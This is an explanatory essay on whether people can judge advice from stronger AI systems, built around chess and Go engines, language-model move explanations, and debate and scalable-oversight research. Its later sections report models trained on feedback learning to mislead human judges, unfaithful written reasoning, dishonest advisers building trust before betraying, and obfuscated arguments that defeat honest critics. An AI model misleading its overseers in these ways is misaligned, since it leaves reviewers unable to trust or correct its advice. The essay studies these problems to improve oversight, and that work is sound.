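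Shin Jinseo won the second game by 4.5 points with the help of a 53-move corner sequence he had learned from engines. Professionals call it the AlphaGo joseki, a joseki being a standard series of moves. It settled about a quarter of the board in five minutes and left KataGo less room to create complications. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin chose the sequence, while Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo did. Either way, Shin didn't need to know why each move was right, but he had to know the moves, since a single error in such a sequence can do serious damage.

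In the third game, he deliberately chose an unfamiliar opening. He told reporters that he knew a reply to KataGo's first move that regularly led to similar games with a high win rate, but wanted to try something new. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, he said that KataGo probably knew the new line and he did not. He was happy with his position after the opening and won by 11.5 points. This is better evidence that he could apply his judgement to a new situation, although he began with a large lead and only needed to keep it.

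Shin Jinseo kept his lead with moves that review software would have rated poorly. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional, said that Shin knowingly accepted small losses in one corner to reduce the complications, according to Segye Ilbo. Shin also observed that KataGo took no desperate risks when it was behind. A program designed to set traps for a weaker opponent might have given him more trouble.

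Three games are too few to tell how strong he is at this handicap. He won two of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for his chance of winning each game. If that chance had been only 10%, roughly what professionals managed against FineArt, he would have won the series about 3% of the time. His chance under these conditions was therefore probably higher than 10%, but perhaps not by much. He said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

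The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes Park's view that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult. That is plausible, but nobody can test this by replaying the series with a champion who never used an engine. The games show that a very strong player can use an engine's knowledge against it, but not that he could explain KataGo's moves or recognise which of them were mistakes.

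### What the lessons cost

Shin Jinseo had trained with engines for years and still spent more than a month preparing for these three games. The professionals in the Korean study improved gradually over more than two years. Roycroft studied a single chess ending for a long time and only partly mastered it. The four grandmasters learned much faster, but they started with exceptional skill and still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

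A reviewer usually has minutes or hours to judge one flagged move. The system may be able to show a line of play or a few examples immediately, but the reviewer also needs time to practise, get answers wrong and try again. Even a reviewer with a free week might not know what to study if nobody has identified the concept behind the flag.

An organisation can do some of this training in advance. If a hospital's system often flags the same kind of drug combination, its pharmacists can study fifty old cases before they have to judge a new one. This works only if somebody has recorded what happened to the patients, because the pharmacists need those outcomes to check their judgments. They may also have to repeat part of the training when the hospital replaces the system, since the new one may rely on different concepts.

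## Can a language model put an engine's reasons into words?

Few reviewers can spend months studying an engine's output. Most would rather read a sentence that gives the reason for a move, but engines can't write one. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world chess champion, as saying that people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why".

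Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently about chess but play it much worse than engines do. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimate ratings of 2,071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the scale used by the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2,730.

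An obvious remedy is to have the engine evaluate the move and the language model write the explanation. Suppose an engine flags a chess move and the language model writes that the move leaves Black's king short of defenders. That sentence is fluent if it reads like a good annotation, true if the king does lack defenders, and faithful if the lack of defenders is what made the engine's evaluation fall. A fluent sentence can still be false, and even a true one can be unfaithful or irrelevant to the move.

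### Fluent but false

In 2018, Jhamtani and colleagues trained a program to comment on chess moves by imitating comments from an online forum. Later systems also used an engine. In 2022, Lee and colleagues generated commentary from the engine's evaluation of a move and its suggested continuations. In 2025, Jaechang Kim and colleagues used a chess network's activations to score 21 concepts and gave a language model the five most relevant. Researchers often graded such commentary by its similarity to human comments or had another language model grade it. Neither method reliably detects false statements about the board.

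Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, gave six language models 325 chess positions, each with a move to explain to an intermediate player. A language model equipped with chess software then split each commentary into small claims and tested each one. One commentary said that a move centralised the queen, attacked a bishop and prepared to invade along a file. The queen was in the centre, but it did not attack the bishop, and a pawn blocked the file.

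The researchers also had four of the models write commentary with access to the chess software, including the engine Stockfish. For 125 positions, they compared the commentary with the ideas in an expert's annotation.

| Model | False claims, no tools | False claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
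| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

The tools more than halved GPT-5.4's false claims but didn't improve its coverage of the experts' ideas. A model can use them to look up which squares a bishop attacks, but it still has to decide which of many true facts matter. The coverage figures somewhat understate the quality of the commentaries, since a sound idea doesn't count if the expert didn't mention it. The error rates are probably too low, because when the checking program accepted a claim as correct, four human players agreed with it only 14–57% of the time, although the researchers counted "mostly correct" as disagreement.

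The results are worse for recognising bad moves, the task that matters most to a reviewer. Of the 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, and its score implies that about five of those were bad. A random choice of 39 moves would have included about six. With tools, it caught all 41 bad moves and wrongly criticised only two good ones, but mostly by repeating Stockfish's verdict in words. The remaining errors with tools were concentrated in tactics, where the models overlooked defences or misjudged whether an idea worked.

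Asking a second language model to grade the text is a poor safeguard. One such model gave high relevance scores to about 40% of the commentaries in which at least half the claims were false.

### True, but is it the reason?

A program that explains moves could avoid false claims by only listing where the pieces stand. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, therefore test whether a true statement is relevant to the move's quality. They treat an explanation as a motif that is either present or absent, and have the language model write a short program that checks any position for it. If the motif is a real reason to prefer a move, it should be present in later positions that keep the move's advantage and absent from those that have lost it.

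They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept an advantage of about one pawn, or roughly a 60% chance of winning, and an alternative lost it. Stockfish then played on from both moves, which produced three groups of positions:

- positives, which follow the best move and keep its advantage;
- negatives, which follow the alternative;
- near misses, which follow the best move until the same player makes a weaker move later and loses the advantage.

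The language model sees four positives and four negatives. The researchers then test its motif on 24 positions it has not seen, eight from each group, and calculate

score = the lowest of (share of positives with a yes, share of negatives with a no, share of near misses with a no).

One of their examples is the motif "Black has a pawn on d6". The pawn is present in the positives and absent from the negatives, but it is also present in the near misses, where the advantage has disappeared, so it can't be what the advantage consisted of. If the motif gives the right answer for every positive and negative but the wrong one for every near miss, its average accuracy is 67%, but its score is 0%.

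Press and Golubev left out forced checkmates because the engine's line already explains them. They also kept only quiet positions, with no check or obvious capture. The test is therefore weighted towards positions where a line of play alone is not enough to explain the move.

Language models did badly when the researchers simply asked them for motifs. The best of the eight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 17.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1%. Many irrelevant details will separate any four positions from any other four, and the models tended to pick one of those. For example, one of Fable 5's motifs required White's queen to be on d1 and Black's on a5.

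### Looking for motifs that matter

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, first collects motifs that matter in general and then selects the ones that fit a particular move. For the first step, they used 200,000 chess positions. The player to move was clearly ahead in half of them and clearly behind in the other half. A language model proposes a motif, and BinProp calculates

Δ = (share of winning positions with the motif) − (share of losing positions with the motif).

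For example, the player to move has more material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so Δ for that motif is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif only if its Δ is more than one point, and if two motifs largely duplicate each other, it keeps the one with the larger Δ. The language model then gets the result, often with positions where the motif was wrong, and proposes another motif. The loop runs 100 times.

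To explain a move, BinProp checks every motif in the collection against the four positives and four negatives. A motif's fit is the lower of two numbers, the share of positives that have it and the share of negatives that lack it. BinProp ranks the motifs by Δ × fit and reports the top three. A material motif with a Δ of 0.56 and a fit of 0.75 scores 0.42, so it ranks above a motif with a fit of 1 and a Δ of 0.10.

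The sentences are written last. A script fills in a template to produce text such as "White's bishop on d3 attacks g6 and h7", a language model rewrites it, and another script checks what it can against the board. The score applies to the yes-or-no program, not to these sentences.

With BinProp, Fable 5's score rose from 3.1% to 29.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 6.2% to 20.5%. All eight models improved, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain was small enough to be due to chance. In Go, with KataGo as the referee, Fable 5 rose from 15.9% to 31.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 24.5% to 30.0%. When asked directly, one model had proposed a Go motif that required three black stones on a fixed stretch of the board. BinProp's motifs include ideas any Go teacher would recognise, such as how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties. In draughts, however, BinProp lowered Fable 5's score from 35.5%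 to 24.1%.

Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's Move 37 and found three motifs that appeared after it but not after KataGo's top three alternatives. They looked only eight moves ahead, whereas Wu thinks the value of the move depends on the next 50 to 100 moves.

### How good is a score of 30%?

A program that tossed a coin for each position would be right about half the time in each group, and the lowest of its three results would average about 35%, higher than any chess or Go score in the study. The comparison is a little unfair, because a real motif tends to be present in nearly all or nearly none of a group of similar positions, which makes very low scores easy to get. Even so, a rise from 3% to 30% doesn't by itself prove that the new motifs contain more knowledge of chess.

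A separate check gives better evidence. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs and used them to pick the better of two continuations. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets matched Stockfish's choice more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

It is also unclear which part of BinProp accounts for its performance. In shorter runs, three of the four best models did better when they proposed each motif independently, without feedback. In another comparison, choosing at random among the motifs that fit the example positions worked about as well as ranking them. When the researchers ranked motifs by Δ alone, without requiring them to fit, one model's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%. The important step seems to be checking each proposed reason against what happens after this particular move.

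Some of the motifs would be hard for a person to use. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 chess motifs combine several ideas. One of them applies if there is a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, subject to further conditions about material and safety. A rule like that may be too complex to learn, as the three-move rule was in the Island Game. But Opus 5, another Anthropic model, scored 29.1% with motifs that mostly contain a single idea, so simpler motifs may score almost as well.

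Fifteen titled chess players, none of them grandmasters, compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting. Each question showed two positions and two explanations by the same model, and the player chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better. Players chose BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time, and chance would give 50%. On the questions where everyone agreed, BinProp's share rose to 74.6%, but that interval also includes 50%.

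These players could check the explanations against their own judgment of the positions, so their preferences are weaker evidence about explanations of moves that no human reader understands. The study also didn't test whether reading the explanations helped anyone make better decisions.

### A program that plays and explains

Bhaskar and colleagues instead built a single program, QUEEN, that both chooses a move and explains it. They joined a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero to a small language model, so the language model receives the chess network's activations rather than just a few numbers and lines of play. They first trained QUEEN to use those activations by having it answer questions with definite answers, such as which pieces stand on a given file or which could give check after a given move. They then trained it to imitate explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for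 15,000 positions.

The main part of the training resembles the way programmers build an endgame table, but with text instead of numbers. QUEEN explains a position and names three promising moves, then explains the position each move leads to. Another language model, told to add nothing of its own, combines those three explanations into a new one for the original position. The new explanation describes why one move is best and what is wrong with the others. The researchers discard it if its line of play is worse than the one in QUEEN's first explanation, and train QUEEN on the rest. After training, QUEEN can write immediately what it previously had to look a move further ahead to find.

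Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's rating from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's. The final rating comes from only 32 games, but the improvement is far too large to be luck.

The researchers evaluated the explanations in three ways. They measured playing strength to see whether the recommended moves were good. They also checked QUEEN's main line with Stockfish and found no mistakes in about two thirds of the positions, a slightly better rate than the other models'. Finally, they had GPT-5.6 Sol mark the prose from 1 to 5. QUEEN got 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for using chess ideas correctly and describing the purpose of each move. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own explanations 3.61 on that measure. None of the three evaluations involved human readers.

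A judge may be biased when it scores its own work, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 3.30, also scored higher than QUEEN. On this evidence, QUEEN plays about 500 points better than Gemini but describes ideas less well. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that when QUEEN invents a motif, the combining step can carry it into the next round. The filter wouldn't catch this, because it compares moves, not words. Better play therefore improved the recommendation and the line of play, but the stated reasons were still not as good as those given by weaker players.

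A related experiment suggests that access to the engine's network can still help. *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a language model trained to comment on chess. Both received the engine's top moves and evaluations as text, and one also received the engine's network activations. Twelve players rated at least 1,700 preferred the commentary from the version with activations in 72.2% of 180 judgments. They also scored it higher for accuracy and, by a wider margin, for insight.

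Harini and colleagues conclude that text preserves what is happening on the board but loses why a move is strong. Their result supports the narrower claim that the reason is lost before the commentary is written, when the engine's assessment is reduced to a short list of moves and numbers, which is also what most review software shows its users. Both versions wrote their commentary in ordinary English, and the better one evidently got more of the reason into it.

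### Can people use a written plan?

Cui and colleagues measured whether people play better after reading an explanation, which is a stronger test than asking which text they prefer. For each chess puzzle, Stockfish supplied the best move at every turn and up to three strong replies by the opponent. OpenAI's o3 turned these moves into a short written plan. Thirty students each worked through 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics, ten with no help, ten with the book's solution, and ten with o3's plan. The text stayed on the screen while they played, as it would for a reviewer.

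The researchers converted Stockfish's evaluation of the final position into a winning probability. They calculated this once for the opponent's strongest reply at each turn, and once for whichever of up to three replies the student handled worst. Perfect play would have given a 72% chance of winning in both cases.

| Help | Strongest reply only | Worst of up to three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 44% |
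| Book's solution | 57% | 53% |
| o3's plan | 60% | 51% |

When the opponent played the strongest reply, students given o3's plan closed more than half of the gap between unaided students and perfect play. They closed only about a quarter of it when the opponent could play other replies, even though o3 had written the plan from a tree that included them. The benefit of the book's solutions fell less. The difference between o3's plan and the book's solutions is small compared with the spread among students, so it could be chance, but both clearly helped.

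One puzzle suggests why the book's solutions might hold up better. The book explains in a single sentence that White can give up the queen because a knight fork wins it back. The plan from o3 goes through the opponent's replies one by one and mistakenly says the first capture takes a pawn, when it takes a knight. Knowing about the fork lets a student look for it after an unexpected reply, instead of having to find the right entry in a list of moves and trust it.

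Naming a motif is not enough either. When o3 itself played a larger set of puzzles, it scored 62% without help and 61% with a list of relevant concepts such as "fork". It scored 81% with a written plan based on the engine's moves and 85% with the tree of moves itself. The book's sentence works because it names the concept and gives the moves that make it apply.

Puzzles of this kind depend on exact sequences of moves, so the study shows that language can convey reasons a good line of play would also convey. It leaves open whether language can convey the kind of judgement that made Move 37 hard to explain.

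### Is it the engine's reason?

Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well a motif separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning. BinProp uses Stockfish's moves and evaluations but never looks inside its network. It would give the same explanations for any engine that produced the same moves and evaluations, however that engine computed them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a similar test from earlier research, in which researchers randomise a network's weights. If a method's output stays the same afterwards, the method can't be explaining the network.

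QUEEN has access to a chess network, but its explanations don't give that network's reasons either. In positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from the network in 53.8% of cases. In those cases, it was explaining a move the network didn't prefer. Bhaskar and colleagues take the disagreement as evidence that QUEEN doesn't simply copy the network's choice and then make up an explanation for it.

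Faithfulness doesn't matter much if the reviewer can check the reason. A reviewer can confirm that a database's only backup is on the same disk, and that is a good reason not to delete the database, whatever made the system flag the command. Faithfulness matters more when the reviewer can't check, because an unfaithful explanation could give a plausible reason for a flag that the system raised over something trivial, such as a file name that resembled one from an earlier accident.

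A language model that reasons in writing before it answers does not necessarily show the reader how it reached its decision. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four-in-a-row on a small board. The models wrote out lines of play much as a person would, considering a move, the opponent's reply and sometimes further moves. The researchers extracted these lines from 14 models' reasoning and tested which parts predicted the move each model chose. For every model they could analyse, a formula that used only the position right after each candidate move predicted the choice better than one that used the whole line.

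The researchers then deleted parts of the reasoning from three models and let them choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32%, 39% and 60% of cases, so the writing did influence the choice. When they put back only the passages about the move's immediate consequences, the decision differed from the original in less than 5% of cases. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well reduced this by at most 2.1 percentage points. A reviewer who read the full text would naturally have taken the deeper lookahead for the reason, although the models would nearly always have made the same choice without it.

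This is one simple game, and ignoring the deeper lines may be sensible for a model that often gets them wrong. But researchers have found similar gaps in other tasks. *Legibility Is Not Interpretability*, a 2026 paper on written reasoning, cites experiments in which language models often followed a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning, and others in which a model kept writing long after it had settled on an answer. The paper also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. Written reasoning may therefore be more reliable on a hard problem that the model has to work through in writing than on an easy one.

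Most fields have no equivalent of Stockfish to determine whether a small change to a case removes the danger, but a reviewer can sometimes make such a change and see whether the system still gives its warning. Suppose a hospital's system flags a dose and writes that the patient's kidneys are too weak to clear the drug. A pharmacist can check the kidney results to see whether this is true, then run the system again with normal results. If the flag remains, weak kidneys were not the only reason for it, and perhaps not a reason at all. If it disappears, the pharmacist knows that the system responded to the kidney results, but still has to decide whether the dose is dangerous.

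## Can a weaker player tell honest advice from misleading advice?

A pharmacist who reruns a dosing system with different kidney results is checking for mistakes rather than deception. But a system could also mislead people on purpose, or its training could have rewarded it for convincing them whether or not it was right. It could then defend a harmful dose as fluently as a safe one. Researchers can study this problem safely in chess by asking a strong player to give bad advice and then measuring the damage with an engine.

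### An adviser that may want you to lose

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed an experiment in which a chess player gets advice from a far stronger program. Developers would train one version to make the player win and another to make the player lose, and a random draw would decide which version the player gets. The player would know the odds but not the result, and the odds would be bad enough that ignoring all the advice is better than following all of it.

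The disloyal program can't recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to steer the game towards positions where a bad move looks good and does its damage a few moves later. The player can't identify the loyal program by what it says, because the disloyal one can say the same things. The best move can also look absurd, as many moves from endgame tables do, so a loyal program that always recommends it may lose the player's trust. Miller and colleagues conclude that the loyal program may need to suggest moves that are strong and also look strong to the player. A program following that policy would not have recommended Move 37 to the commentators in Seoul.

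Loyalty, like faithfulness, matters less when the player can check the advice, as with a forced checkmate in three moves. A disloyal program that gave the same advice would be helping the player win. It could still mislead by omission, for example by showing a sound line that wins a pawn and leaving out one that wins the queen.

To measure how much the advice is worth, the player would choose a move first, then see the program's suggestions and either keep the original move or switch to one of them. Miller and colleagues particularly wanted to know how likely it must be that the program is loyal before a well-trained player should listen to it at all. They would consider a threshold of 40% worse than one of 20%.

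### Deception Chess

In 2023 Zane, a member of the online forum LessWrong, organised similar games with human advisers. Each player had three advisers, one honest and two dishonest, who argued with one another in a group chat. *Deception Chess* describes the first game. The player, Alex, was rated roughly 800 to 900, and his strongest adviser about 1600. A player rated 700 points above an opponent is expected to score about 98% against them. Alex played against a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300.

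Zane was the honest adviser, and two users called Adam and aphyer were the liars. At first the liars mostly suggested good moves to gain Alex's trust. At move 17, Adam proposed a pawn advance that became Alex's first big mistake. Zane had overlooked the opponent's reply and didn't object, so having an honest adviser didn't protect Alex from this mistake.

At move 21, Zane wanted Alex to put his queen on a central square. The liar aphyer also thought this was clearly the best move, so argued against it, saying the queen could get trapped and the idea was probably a plot by Zane. Alex believed this and played a quieter move. When the players checked the game with an engine, they found that the queen really could have been trapped, so aphyer's invented worry had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

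Zane later recommended a pawn push that would have led to a simpler, winning position. The push involved a sacrifice, so everyone was suspicious, and Alex played something else. Afterwards Zane wondered whether it would have been better not to suggest suspicious-looking moves, even correct ones. The loyal program in the proposal by Miller and colleagues has the same difficulty.

Alex won. He had tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers, avoided positions that seemed risky, and took it as a strong sign when all three advisers agreed. He felt he had played better than he would have alone. But when he had to say who was honest, he put 70% on aphyer, who was planning to betray him. Miller and colleagues had also foreseen that a dishonest adviser might spend so long building trust with good moves that the player would no longer need help. This happened to aphyer, because the opponent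 collapsed earlier than he had expected, before the planned betrayal.

Max, the player in the second game, was new to chess. His advisers, Conor, Blake and Henri, were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and only Conor was honest. Max sometimes misunderstood chess notation, which led him to push the wrong pawn at move 15. At move 22, Blake suggested taking a rook with a knight. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but Max was afraid of running out of time and took the rook at once. White captured his queen on the next move and checkmated him twelve turns later.

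Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he named Henri with 90% confidence. Max still lost, though he may have identified the liars only after the damage was done, while Alex won despite trusting a liar most. A reviewer's skill at spotting liars is thus a poor measure of how good their decisions are. Max's opponent could refute his blunder with the very next move, but an honest warning about it didn't help because Max didn't stop to look.

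Readers disagreed about the notation. One argued that confusion over it was part of what the experiment should measure, because people who need expert help are often confused about the basics, and good advisers should notice and deal with that. Another replied that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers.

Two games are too few to show how often players see through bad advice. The notation and the clock helped the liars in the second game, and the wider gap in skill may have helped them too. Neither player faced the same opponent alone or with only honest advisers, so it isn't clear how much the advice helped or harmed them. The games are more useful for showing how an honest adviser can lose an argument. Conor could rarely discuss lines longer than one or two moves with Max, so he had to argue from general principles, which the liars could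 do just as well.

### Questioning both sides

In *AI debate*, posted on the same forum later in 2023, Richard Willis presented two chess positions, each with two advisers who recommended different moves. Willis wrote everything the advisers said. For the first position, readers could only read a finished exchange, in which the honest adviser defended its move with a line of 18 plies. Three readers, with ratings from about 1450 to 2100 on different scales, all chose the dishonest adviser's move, although Willis conceded that it wasn't much worse. The 1450 player had at first preferred the honest adviser's move, but found such a long line impossible to check and began to suspect a trick.

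In the second position, the same player could question both advisers and did so at length, but still trusted the liar with 75% confidence and chose its move. According to the engine, White would have been about two pawns ahead after the honest adviser's move but was about two pawns behind after the liar's. The liar had shown a line that seemed to rule out Black's best reply. The player asked trick questions about other replies but never asked the honest adviser about that one. Even after following the engine's refutation for 12 plies, the player couldn't see why Black was winning.

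The two advisers in this position didn't respond to each other, so the honest one couldn't challenge the false line, as it could have in a debate.

### One adviser or two

Most reviewers today have only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in "consultancy", an experimental set-up in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers.

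*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two set-ups. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. The models could read and quote the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and a single adviser argued for the wrong one half the time.

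| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and keeping the most convincing. This made model judges less accurate with a single adviser and more accurate in debates. When human judges with a single adviser made mistakes, it was usually because they had failed to get the crucial quotations from an adviser defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent would have had every reason to supply those quotations.

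Human judges who only read the debate transcripts were also more accurate when they were confident. They were at least 75% sure of their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were correct. An organisation could let reviewers decide the cases they feel sure about and send the rest elsewhere. But these judges had practised for weeks, unlike the chess player who was 75% confident in the liar's advice.

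In this experiment the judges lacked information, not skill. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the checked quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story. A Go reviewer already sees the whole board but lacks the skill to judge it, so no quotation would settle the argument.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of gap by having weaker language models judge stronger ones on nine tasks. Debate gave better results than a single adviser throughout. But in the tasks on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate was hardly better than no adviser. One of the two mid-strength judges did slightly better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), the other showed no clear gain (p = 0.1), and the weakest judge did better alone.

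In another setup, the adviser argued for whichever answer it thought was right, as a system that flags moves would. It chose correctly 84% of the time on those same tasks, but the judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When a second adviser argued against it, the judges caught many more of its wrong choices but also rejected more of its right ones. A second adviser is therefore most useful where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal.

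The judges were models standing in for people. Experiments with model judges may understate how much a debate would help a human reviewer, given the difference that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### Convincing without being right

A system can mislead people even if nobody intends it to. Developers often train language models on human feedback by collecting people's ratings of answers, training a second program to predict those ratings, and adjusting the model until its answers score well. If people sometimes rate convincing wrong answers highly, the training rewards such answers.

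Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, 35 people experienced in such work had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a short program, which they could run and test. After training, people approved the models' output more often, but the output was hardly more accurate. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

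| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, ratings from general chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the few simple tests the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs but still made more mistakes.

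Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found serious bugs in the training code. In the reading task, the software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer had enough information to determine the answer, and a model that can't find the right answer can still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the bugs and used a newer model in the version with chatbot users' ratings, training made the answers much more accurate and the misleading effect disappeared.

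So the study is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, though Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions. Their criticism weakens the finding about people much less, because the human judges accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers in the reading task, regardless of how the models came to write that way. A hospital that chose its warning system by how often doctors accepted its explanations could end up with a persuasive system instead of an accurate one, especially if the doctors had only three minutes per case.

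### Does a wider gap make judging harder?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) related success in debates to the Elo gap between the judge and the debaters. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They then had the models debate and judge one another, and gave each model separate ratings as a judge and as a debater.

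On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at persuading judges. This is encouraging because it suggests that a better judge helps and stronger debaters do no harm. Engels and colleagues expected that debaters' ratings would not rise with their general ratings, because the two sides work against each other. Two other sets of questions showed a similar pattern, but in a fourth, models with higher general ratings were hardly better even as judges. Each set had only 20 questions.

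They estimate from their fitted lines that overseeing a debater 400 points stronger would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimate is this low even with a chain of overseers in which each model, once checked, helps to check a stronger one. The models in the study were at most 274 points apart, so the 400-point figure is an extrapolation.

A 400-point gap in ratings based on users' votes also isn't equivalent to a 400-point gap in Go, where AlphaGo Zero was perhaps 1,500 points above the best professionals. The study doesn't show how well a professional would judge a debate between two copies of AlphaGo Zero. It does suggest that having an opponent isn't enough when the judge is weak.

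### From a whole tree to one disputed line

In the experiments so far, the judge read the whole exchange and decided which debater was more convincing. The original idea of debate was for the debaters to narrow their disagreement until the judge had only one small question to answer.

With Go engines, this means playing out one line of moves instead of the whole tree, as Irving and colleagues suggested for two copies of AlphaZero. Disputes outside games can also narrow to a single line of argument.

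*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes one step that depends on a library of ready-made code, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A person can now settle the dispute by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

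In theory the saving is enormous. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect, a bit being a single yes or no. If a circuit with s elementary operations can compute the answer, the number needed is at most

log₂(s) + 3.

For a million operations, that is about 23 bits.

This theory treats human judgement as an oracle that answers whatever question the debate ends with. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable if the last question is about a version number or whether some stones have come off the board. It fails if the last question is whether White's position in the centre is slightly better, because the reviewer already couldn't judge positions at the end of a line of play. Debate reduces the number of positions a person has to judge but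 doesn't make any of them easier to judge.

### Flaws hidden in too many steps

A dishonest debater can also use the narrowing against an honest one. Suppose the dishonest debater defends a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, and neither side can find the one step that is wrong. The honest debater may have good grounds for rejecting the conclusion, but the rules require it to name a faulty step. If it guesses, it will pick a sound step 999 times out of 1,000 and lose. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it arose unplanned in debates between people.

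Engines could easily have the same problem. An engine's value network may rate a position as safe even though its search hasn't found the defence that makes it safe. The engine would be right to reject the claim that the position is lost, but it would have no line to show the judge.

One earlier solution was to make the debaters write out the complete argument in a form that a person could check. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to produce the whole argument. The latest reply, prover-estimator debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, changes what the critic has to do. One model, the prover, still breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the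 debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't find such an error, the estimator wins.

In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator could give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable, because it can't locate the flaw either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover has.

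This also causes some correct arguments to fail. If all 1,000 steps were sound, the prover could object only that each probability should be 100% instead of 99.9%, and that difference is too small to win with. The theorem therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims don't change the conclusion much. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision names them as co-authors.

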